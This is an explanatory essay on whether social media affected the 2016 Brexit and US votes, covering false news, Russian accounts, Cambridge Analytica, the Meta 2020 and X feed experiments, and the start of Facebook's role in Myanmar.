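Britain voted to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016, by 51.9% to 48.1%, and Donald Trump won the American presidency on 8 November. Both results surprised most forecasters, and many people on the losing sides blamed Facebook and Twitter. The evidence that the platforms decided either vote is weak. Most people saw little false news or Russian propaganda, and researchers who looked for an effect on votes didn't find one. But their methods could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, which might have mattered in the closest American states.

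### The techlash

Two days after the American election, Zuckerberg said it was "a pretty crazy idea" that false news on Facebook had influenced it. A New York Times editorial soon attacked the company for spreading such stories, and in December Hillary Clinton, who had lost to Trump, warned of an "epidemic of malicious fake news", according to *What is Wrong with Social Media?*, an essay in the Socialist Register. Earlier critics had complained of private rules and hidden rankings, which most users never noticed. After the votes for Trump and Brexit, critics could point to a specific harm, and about half the voters in each country wanted an explanation for it. According to the essay, blaming social media was partly wishful thinking, because it implied that fixing social media might undo both results.

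Journalists call the public's turn against the technology companies the "techlash". Zuckerberg told his staff in 2019 that Facebook had received about ten years of glowing press, but that much had changed since the 2016 elections. A technology critic who writes as Joanne disputes this history in *some old notes on the techlash*. She traces the word to a 2013 article in The Economist, which predicted that the public would come to see the "tech elite" as it saw bankers and oilmen. That year Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed mass surveillance, and newspapers began to investigate the industry more seriously. Protesters in San Francisco smashed a piñata in the shape of a Google commuter bus.

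Criticism was easy to find by 2013, but the companies could still ignore it. Tufekci said in a 2018 Frontline interview (*Zeynep Tufekci*) that academics had warned about centralised platforms for years and that the warnings were "mostly ignored". She had urged friends at Facebook to hire many more people who knew the languages and politics of the countries it served. The company publicly promised to do so only after the American election.

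### How much false news did people see?

*Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) covers 156 false stories from the three months before the American vote. Facebook users shared the 115 stories that favoured Trump 30.3 million times and the 41 that favoured Clinton 7.6 million times. One story, shared more than a million times, claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. Many of the publishers, including teenagers in the Macedonian town of Veles, simply wanted advertising revenue. The teenagers wrote stories favouring each candidate and earned tens of thousands of dollars.

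Allcott and Gentzkow assumed at most 20 page visits per share, so the 38 million shares would have led to up to 760 million visits, or only about three for each of the country's roughly 248 million adults. In their survey of 1,208 people after the election, about 15% said they remembered seeing a typical false headline, but 14% said the same of headlines that the researchers had invented. From this small gap, Allcott and Gentzkow estimated that the average adult saw and remembered 1.14 of the false stories.

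They then asked how persuasive those stories would have had to be to change the result. Another study had estimated that one extra television advertisement changes vote shares by about 0.02 percentage points. If a false story works as well as an advertisement, the 1.14 stories the average adult read would have changed vote shares by about 0.023 points. Clinton's easiest route to the presidency was to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which she lost by 0.23, 0.72 and 0.77 points. To erase the largest of those margins, in Wisconsin, about 0.385% of voters would have had to switch from Trump to her. So even if every false story had favoured Trump, each would have had to be about 17 times as persuasive as a television advertisement. If the average adult read three stories instead, the figure falls to about six.

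A false story might well be more persuasive than an advertisement. News that the Pope had endorsed Trump would surprise a Catholic voter far more than another campaign slogan. The list of stories was also incomplete, and the estimates leave out people who saw a headline in their feed without clicking. On the other hand, the calculation counts readers who didn't believe the story or already supported Trump.

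False news also spread unevenly, which averages do not show. *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election* (Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, 2020) analyses the web browsing of 2,525 Americans who had agreed to have it recorded. About 44% visited at least one untrustworthy site in the five and a half weeks around the election, but such sites supplied only 5.9% of the news articles that people read. The fifth of the public with the most conservative reading habits made 62% of the visits. Facebook did help to spread this material. People had been on Facebook just before 15.1% of their visits to untrustworthy articles, compared with 5.9% of their visits to ordinary news. Of 111 people who read a story that fact-checkers had debunked, only three also read the fact-check.

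On Twitter, false news was even more concentrated. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 accounts to voter registration records. One per cent of these users received 80% of the links to false news sources, and 0.1% posted nearly 80% of them. The researchers estimated that the average person, excluding the heaviest users, saw about ten such links in the last month of the campaign. This assumes that people see 5% of what appears in their feed.

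The best-known evidence that false news changed votes comes from a post-election survey by Gunther, Beck and Nisbet, which found that people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 were less likely to report voting for Clinton if they believed false stories about her. But as Guess and colleagues point out, the survey can't show that these people had even heard the stories before they voted. People who already disliked Clinton would also be more likely to believe damaging stories about her. There is some evidence from Twitter that influence ran in this direction, from political preference to false news. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2019) reports that the activity of Trump's supporters drove that of the top spreaders of false news, while the leading accounts spreading traditional centre and left-leaning news drove the activity of Clinton's supporters.

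### The Russian accounts

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Its staff posed as Americans online. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2019 that they had tried to divide Americans by race and ideology, and that their work was part of Russia's covert support for Trump. In 2016 they organised two protests on the same Texas street, one against Islam and one in its defence.

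In October 2017 Facebook told Congress that up to 126 million Americans might have seen the agency's posts over about two years. Twitter said that users had seen tweets from automated Russian accounts up to 288 million times in two and a half months. The Times of Israel's *‘We must do better,’ social media giants tell Congress* described the tweets as "seen by up to 288 million", which suggests 288 million people, more than the roughly 245 million adults in the United States. Twitter's figure counted views, and one person can see hundreds of tweets.

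All these figures measure *reach*, the number of people who might have seen something or the number of times they saw it. The *effect* of a post is what people do differently because of it. Suppose a false story appears in the feeds of 1,000 voters, 50 of them notice it and 25 believe it. If 20 of those 25 already support the candidate it favours, the story can win over at most five people. It might also encourage some of the other 20 to vote, but its effect is still far smaller than its reach. Facebook's lawyer told the senators that the Russian posts had made up about one in 23,000 items in users' feeds.

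Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tested for an effect directly. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and again in late October 2016, and learned after the election how these people voted. They also collected the posts of the accounts each person followed, so they could count the Russian posts each might have seen.

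One per cent of the users received 70% of the Russian posts. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so most of the propaganda went to people who were likely to vote for Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day (the median user's contained none), along with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

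Eady and colleagues then checked whether people who received more Russian posts had moved further towards Trump since the spring. Comparing people with their own earlier answers rules out fixed traits, such as upbringing, as explanations. They found no meaningful relationship between the posts and people's views on eight policy issues, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate was that the posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 points, with a 90% range from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher.

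They compared the top of this range with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, but that comparison needs two adjustments. Each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a 0.78-point shift changes it by 1.56 points. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so the change across the whole electorate would be about 0.33 points if Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else. That would not have changed the result in Wisconsin, but it would have in Michigan. This limit is not completely certain because users were not exposed to the Russian posts at random. People who chose to follow accounts that shared such posts may have differed from other users in ways that also affected how their opinions changed.

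### Cambridge Analytica

The Russian accounts put messages into people's feeds, whereas Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was accused of using people's private data to choose the messages. Robert Mercer, a hedge-fund manager, had funded the firm, and Steve Bannon, who later ran Trump's campaign, had helped to direct it.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, offered a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which about 300,000 people installed. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, most of whom did not know. Facebook later estimated that the app had obtained data on up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, which used it to predict the personalities of American voters. The scandal broke in March 2018, after an investigation by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the testimony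 of former employees.

The firm advertised that it had about 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and claimed that it could tailor political messages to a person's character. Its critics often believed these claims as readily as its customers did. Tufekci's warning about platforms that could model each voter seemed to have come true.

In 2017 the UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, who enforced data protection law, opened an investigation into political uses of personal data. She sent Parliament her conclusions in October 2020. Her office judged that Cambridge Analytica had exaggerated its models and that they were probably inaccurate, according to ITPro's *Cambridge Analytica models were exaggerated and ineffective, ICO claims*. She also found that the firm had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum, as Research Live's *Cambridge Analytica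 ‘not involved’ in EU referendum, finds ICO* reported. The official Vote Leave campaign had spent 40% of its budget with AggregateIQ, a Canadian company with links to Cambridge Analytica. This shows how much the campaign valued online advertising, but not that the advertisements won votes.

Supporters of Brexit welcomed the letter as proof that the scandal had been a fantasy. Ian Lucas, a former Labour MP, objected in *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (2020) that they had left out half of it, since the Commissioner had also confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump's campaign. Her two findings are compatible, because a product built with unlawfully obtained data may still not work very well.

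### Effects the studies could have missed

A study that finds no effect may have missed a small one. Guess and colleagues could confidently rule out only very large effects of untrustworthy sites, of ten percentage points or more on support for Trump and nine or more on turnout. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total, and no survey of a few thousand people can detect an effect that small. Tiny effects on a large platform can add up to more than that margin, as Facebook's 2010 turnout message did with an estimated 340,000 extra votes, but few of the Russian posts were as prominent.

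Small effects are less likely to have decided the Brexit vote. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so about 635,000 people would have had to switch sides to change the result.

Propaganda may also have kept people at home. The Internet Research Agency encouraged African-Americans to boycott the election or gave them false voting instructions, according to CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought*. Black turnout fell by about seven points between 2012 and 2016, though Obama was no longer on the ballot. Eady and colleagues counted people who abstained as well as those who switched candidates, and found no effect. But their sample roughly matched the voting-age public, so it probably included fewer than 200 Black Americans, too few to detect a modest effect on that group.

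Russian operations may also have worked through the press. Russian hackers stole emails from Clinton's campaign and party, and journalists reported on them for weeks. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argued that the stolen emails changed what the press covered and what the moderators asked in the presidential debates, and that this probably helped Trump. The emails could have influenced people who never saw a Russian post, and counting posts in feeds would not measure that influence. This is the most plausible way that Russia could have decided the election, but it depends much less on Facebook and Twitter than on the judgement of newspaper editors and television producers.

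### A failure of oversight

Many critics reply that the scandals mattered even if they didn't change any votes, because they showed how little anyone outside the companies knew. Facebook learned from a newspaper report in December 2015 that Kogan had passed on its users' data. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the people affected until 2018. It disclosed the Russian advertisements ten months after the American election. Governments did no better. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2020 that British ministers had not sought evidence of Russian interference in the referendum.

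The penalties in Britain were small. Denham's office fined Facebook, Vote Leave, the pro-Brexit group Leave.EU and Emma's Diary, a service for new parents, according to the law firm Wiggin. Facebook's fine was £500,000, the legal maximum at the time. At its 2017 rate, the company took in that much in under ten minutes. Denham later told a House of Commons committee that Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, could no longer serve as a company director.

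This argument is stronger than the claim about votes because it rests on documented conduct and doesn't depend on how many voters were persuaded. *What is Wrong with Social Media?* also makes a tactical case for it. When critics blame Facebook for Trump's victory, its public relations staff can truthfully answer that Facebook didn't cause it, and the company escapes the better-founded complaints. Exaggerating the effect on votes may also have helped Russia. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, giving them a reason to distrust their elections.

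The same lack of outside access limits the research on votes. Eady and colleagues had to rely on Twitter's own list of Russian accounts, and Twitter had not explained in detail how it identified them. About three and a half times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter, but Guess and colleagues could not include Facebook's News Feed because the company restricted access to the data. Some of those restrictions protect users. By 2015 Facebook had stopped apps from collecting data on users' friends, and it tightened access again after the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018, which made a repeat less likely but also made it harder for independent researchers to study the platform.

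## Do ranked feeds change people's politics?

In 2020 Facebook relaxed its limits on outside research for one project and let academics alter the feeds of thousands of consenting users during the American presidential election. The experiments greatly changed what people saw but hardly moved their political attitudes. Later experiments on X (formerly Twitter), run by other researchers without the company's help, did find effects. Turning on X's ranked feed moved users' views on some issues to the right, and pushing hostile posts down the feed made people feel warmer towards the other party. All these effects are small, and experiments that last a few weeks can't measure some of the harms critics worry about most.

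### The 2020 experiments

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study was a collaboration between researchers at Meta and 17 academics. Meta funded the work, but the academics took no money for it and had the final say over the analysis and the text. They also registered their plans before they had the data, so they couldn't choose outcomes based on the results. Much of the interest was in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

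Critics of ranked feeds, including the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, have suggested going back to chronological order, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. The users spent much less time on both platforms. In their Facebook feeds, uncivil posts fell by almost half, while the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Yet the users' polarisation, political knowledge and turnout did not change significantly.

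Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reported on another experiment, in which about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months. Critics had suspected resharing of spreading anger and falsehoods because it is how posts go viral. Without reshares, people saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the comparison group (64% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more). Polarisation stayed the same, but the participants knew less about recent news, because reshares had been bringing them real news as well as false stories.

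The third experiment bears most directly on Pariser's filter bubble. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult user in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

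Nyhan and colleagues then moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of some of their 23,377 participants for three months. The average person in the comparison group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average person in the treated group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. More of the replacements came from politically mixed sources than from the other side, and people became more likely to click on or respond to the like-minded posts they still saw. None of the eight attitudes they measured changed detectably, including affective polarisation, extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. An effect of 0.1 SD is small.

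### Five weeks without Facebook

Feed experiments keep people on the platform, so they can't measure the effect of the platform as a whole. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to stay off the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform in question. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 to stay off it for only the first week, which made the two groups' experiences as similar as possible. Because both groups were away that week, the comparison measures the effect of staying away for the other five.

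Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD, but neither result was statistically significant. The researchers also found no change in polarisation on policy issues and could rule out effects larger than 0.04 SD. Turnout and trust in the election changed little. The clearest change was in political participation, which fell by 0.167 SD among those who left Facebook, mainly because they stopped posting about politics and signing petitions online. They also knew less about the news, by about 0.1 SD. They may also have believed fewer false stories, but that result was too weak to pass the researchers' test.

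Trump's share of the vote between the two main candidates was 1.16 points lower in the group that left Facebook. If that estimate is right, the effect would be large enough to change the winner in a close state. But it just missed the threshold that Allcott and colleagues had set in advance to allow for the number of outcomes they were testing. It also fits badly with their other results. People who left Facebook hardly changed their opinion of Trump, and from that change alone the researchers would have expected a shift in votes less than a third as large. The true effect on votes was probably smaller than the estimate, or zero.

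The participants may also not be typical. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and the 19,857 in the main analysis were people willing to give up the site for the money on offer. People who feel they can't do without Facebook would have turned the offer down. Leaving Facebook may also make less difference in a presidential year, when people hear so much about politics from other sources. An earlier and much smaller experiment, before the 2018 congressional elections, found that leaving reduced polarisation on issues by 0.10 SD.

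### The 63 emergency measures

After the 2020 vote, Facebook feared that false claims of electoral fraud would lead to violence, so it temporarily changed the News Feed with 63 "break-glass" measures. In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes overlapped with the chronological feed experiment. Guess and colleagues had not reported the measures. They had used the ranked feed as their standard of comparison, and Facebook changed it halfway through the experiment.

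The public knows the details of only twelve of the measures, from a leaked memo by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Dean Jackson, who helped write the memo, describes them in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (2024). For some, Facebook's software estimated how likely a post was to be hate speech or incitement and cut its distribution by the same percentage, so a post rated 60% likely lost 60% of its distribution. Facebook also demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud until 30 November, and started again after the attack.

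Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the measures. That drop could partly explain why Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Their result had surprised many people and made Facebook's algorithm look like a protection against misinformation.

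To estimate roughly how much the emergency measures might matter, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, so the ranked feed contained 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have contained about 78 without them. Facebook's usual algorithm would still have shown fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed, but the difference would have been about half as large. The correction is probably smaller, because the experiment began on 24 September and untrustworthy news began to fall only in November. The two teams also measured untrustworthy content differently.

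Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their results and pointed out that they had cautioned against the simple conclusions that Meta drew. They had also written in their original article that a different ranking system might have given different results. But Bagchi and colleagues have a good point about procedure, because the academics registered their plans in advance while the company could change the algorithm they were studying without telling the public. In principle, a platform that knows about a study could improve its algorithm only while the study lasts.

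The dispute is mainly about what people saw. It affects the finding on attitudes only if Facebook's usual feed was polarising enough that the measures hid the effect. The deactivation experiment is a useful check because it ended on election day, before most of the known changes could have had much influence. It also found almost no effect on polarisation.

### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and the project's official observer, spent more than 500 hours watching its meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called it "independence by permission" and advised against copying the arrangement. He explained why in an interview, Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

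The academics never had the raw data on individual users. Meta's staff ran the code, sometimes while sharing a screen. Meta also turned down proposals for new feeds that might reduce polarisation, so the academics could test only fairly simple changes. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that it would have been possible. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

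Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The order had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish. Still, the first headlines in July 2023 suited the company. The project had planned 17 papers, and some came much later. The *Andrew M. Guess* page on the website of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics lists working papers from April and May 2025 on users' emotions and on political advertising.

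Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the results added to research showing little evidence that its platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner told Hendrix that this went beyond what the papers showed, and that no serious researcher had blamed social media alone. He also thought researchers were least likely to find a fall in polarisation during an election campaign.

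The company influenced which questions the academics could ask and when the public heard the answers, but none of this is a reason to think the published numbers are wrong.

### Turning X's algorithm on

The three feed experiments of 2020 all took something away from people who already used Facebook's ranked feed, many of them for years. Nyhan and colleagues chose this design partly for ethical reasons, and warned that adding like-minded material might have a larger effect than removing it. Nobody had tested what happens when someone without a ranked feed starts using one.

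In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following", which made such a test possible. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited American users through the survey company YouGov, without X's involvement. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed before the study and a quarter the chronological one. Some users in each group had to switch, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

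The table gives the difference in percentage points between people who switched and people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome (Gauthier and colleagues) | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
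| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant and none of those in the last column are. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, turning the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD to the right (95% range 0.04 to 0.21), while turning it off had no significant effect. Neither switch changed which party people supported or their affective polarisation.

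A browser extension recorded what several hundred of the participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations' share of posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The conservative share rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and the liberal share rose by only one point, to 33.0%. The change therefore favoured conservatives, though liberal posts remained almost twice as common among these users. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous autumn, but an earlier study had found that its algorithm already favoured right-wing posts when the company introduced it in 2016.

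Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of turning the ranked feed on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. Suppose Ana has always used a chronological feed and follows no activists. She turns on the ranked feed, which shows her posts from activists she has never heard of, and she follows five of them. If she goes back to the chronological feed, she will still see their posts. Ben has used the ranked feed for years and already follows five activists he found there. If a researcher switches him to the chronological feed, he keeps seeing their posts and his opinions don't change. An experiment that recruits only people like Ben will find no effect, even though the ranked feed has already affected them.

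This could explain why the X results differ from Facebook's. By 2020 most participants in the Facebook experiments had spent years joining groups and following Pages, some of which the platform had recommended, and a chronological feed would still have included posts from them. There is some direct evidence for the mechanism in that, after seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

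The explanation is plausible but not yet established. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by less than the share who changed their minds about Trump or Zelensky. Newly followed accounts therefore probably explain only part of the shift, and the rest must come from the ranked feed itself. The researchers never turned the algorithm on for seven weeks and then off again for the same people, so they had to infer that the effect lasts. Nyhan and colleagues did not find that people who had joined Facebook recently responded differently from those who had been there for years, though one might expect a difference if long use had fixed people's opinions.

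The two groups on X may also have differed from the start. The ranked feed was the default, so everyone on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. The result held when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways that surveys don't record. The estimate for turning the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people on one platform, under one owner, during one summer, and the change came mostly from Republicans and independents.

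### Hostile posts

The experiments on whole feeds don't show which posts have an effect. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined what Twitter's engagement ranking promoted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

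The tweets the algorithm chose were more emotional and more hostile towards the other political side, and readers said they felt worse about that side afterwards. Readers did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what people want from political posts, which weakens the companies' usual defence that ranking gives users what they value. Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets people said they wanted to see. It had less anger and hostility but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's own politics, so ranking by what users say they want could narrow what they read.

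In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing people's feeds still affected their feelings after a week, since a reaction to a tweet may be gone within minutes. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign, and had them install a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. In one experiment the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them.

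After seven days, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives wide 95% ranges of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. Democrats and Republicans responded alike. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News. Removing posts could have raised concerns about censorship.

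Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years' growth in American polarisation. The comparison gives a sense of size, but a week of reranking wouldn't necessarily undo three years of hostility. When the researchers measured people's feelings the day after the experiment, its effects on anger and sadness had already disappeared. They had also chosen committed Democrats and Republicans who saw a fair amount of politics on X and used it on a computer. About 11% of what these people saw counted as hostile, whereas Nyhan and colleagues classed only about 3% of what people saw on Facebook in 2020 as uncivil. The two measures differ, but they suggest that Facebook had less to remove, which may be why cleaner feeds there made no difference.

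It is less clear why Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation. If X's algorithm promotes hostile posts, and hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, turning the algorithm on should have made them colder. Perhaps the ordinary algorithm adds fewer hostile posts than the researchers' version did. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, so a feed that ranks by engagement may mostly add political posts of all kinds. The effect may also fade as people get used to their feed, which they may have done by the time they answered a survey after seven weeks.

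A platform would want to know whether a calmer feed reduces engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss, but their experiment could easily have missed one. People shown fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of posts, against 0.74% in the comparison group, a fall of more than a third if the difference is real. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger test of five alternative ranking systems, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. Its title describes the result as less polarisation without a sacrifice of engagement. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. They found no significant effects on the other seven, which included support for political violence, mental health and political knowledge.

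### Effects that trials of individuals miss

All these experiments compare people whose feed changed with people whose feed did not, so they do not measure the effect of anything the platform does to both groups alike.

Suppose ranked feeds show insults to more people, so politicians insult one another more, television reports it, and everyone's feelings towards the other party cool by five degrees, whether or not they use Facebook. A woman who leaves Facebook for five weeks would still see the insults on television, and her feelings might warm by half a degree. An experiment would measure only that half degree of the five-degree change. No one knows whether the real numbers are similar, but the experiments can't rule it out. Allcott and colleagues make the same point when they write that closing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover.

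A similar problem is that participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked, as Iyer notes. In Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment, most of the estimated extra votes came from close friends of people who had seen the message. If influence spreads between friends like this, some of it reaches the comparison group and makes the two groups look more alike than they should.

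The short length of the experiments matters even more. Affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite. At that rate it grows by 0.002 SD in five weeks. If Facebook had caused all the recent growth, and leaving it stopped further growth without reversing past growth, the deactivation experiment would have found an effect of only 0.002 SD. Its estimates were uncertain by about 0.03 SD either way. Even the three-month experiments were far too short to find such an effect. They can rule out a strong influence that disappears as soon as the feed changes, but not one that builds up slowly and stays.

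This doesn't make a slow effect likely. Americans were becoming more polarised long before Facebook existed, and a theory that no experiment could contradict deserves some suspicion. Short experiments can also exaggerate effects, because people may react strongly to a new feed for a week and then adjust, or find the hostile posts somewhere else.

The feeds also keep changing. González-Bailón and Lazer, two of the academics on the 2020 project, have pointed out that Facebook has since added posts chosen purely by algorithm. Even a perfect estimate from 2020 therefore describes a product that no longer exists. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension between precise statistical estimates and knowledge that applies more broadly. To learn how ranked feeds affect a whole society, researchers have to compare countries, regions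 or periods, usually without the random assignment that makes these experiments convincing.

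## What happened in countries where one platform was most of the internet?

The experiments on ranked feeds mostly took place in the United States, where people also have television, newspapers and thousands of websites. In Myanmar, millions of people came online for the first time after 2014 and used little besides Facebook. The company had almost nobody who could read Burmese. The army used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, before and during the massacres of 2017. Facebook probably made the violence worse, but nobody has measured by how much. Studies of Germany and Russia offer better evidence that a social network can increase hate crime.

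### Cheap phones and free data

Under military rule a SIM card in Myanmar could cost hundreds of dollars, and very few people used the internet. In 2014 two foreign phone companies, Telenor and Ooredoo, began selling SIM cards for about $1.50. According to a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, summarised in the American appeal ruling *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), many phones came with Facebook installed because the company had made deals with phone companies. By 2018 about 20 million of the country's 50 million people used Facebook, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

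In Myanmar, Facebook had hardly anything to replace, while elsewhere it had to draw people away from blogs and older networks. News outlets and government departments in Myanmar published on Facebook because their readers were there.

Facebook also tried to bring poor people online with Free Basics, a limited internet service launched in 2014 under the name Internet.org. Phone companies let their customers open Facebook and some simplified websites without paying for data, but charged them for data to open any other site. A user who read a false story for free could have to pay to check it. Zuckerberg argued that some internet was better than none, and said half of users started paying for full access within 30 days.

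India's telecoms regulator disagreed, and in February 2016 it banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the content, which ended Free Basics there. Later that year a new phone company, Jio, offered free data for the whole internet, prices collapsed, and hundreds of millions of Indians came online. Many of them joined Facebook and WhatsApp. The ban kept phone companies from favouring Facebook, but it did not weaken Facebook's network effects. Free Basics can't explain much of Facebook's dominance in Myanmar, because most people who were online there already used Facebook when it launched in June 2016, and it ended in September 2017.

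### Warnings and reviewers

In an August 2018 investigation, Reuters traced the warnings back to 2013. In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker, met a senior Facebook executive to discuss hate speech in Myanmar. In July 2014 a false story on Facebook that a Muslim tea-shop owner had raped a Buddhist employee set off riots in Mandalay that killed two men. In 2015 David Madden, who ran a technology centre in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that their platform could play the part that radio had played in the 1994 Rwandan genocide.

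Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in 2014 and two in early 2015. By mid-2018 a contractor in Kuala Lumpur employed about 60, and by the end of that year there were about 100, or one for every 200,000 users. Software could not make up for the shortage, partly because many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese letters in a non-standard way. Reuters found that Facebook's translation tool had turned a post calling for the killing of all Muslims in Myanmar into an English sentence about a rainbow. The Rohingya plaintiffs also say Facebook's tool for reporting posts was only in English.

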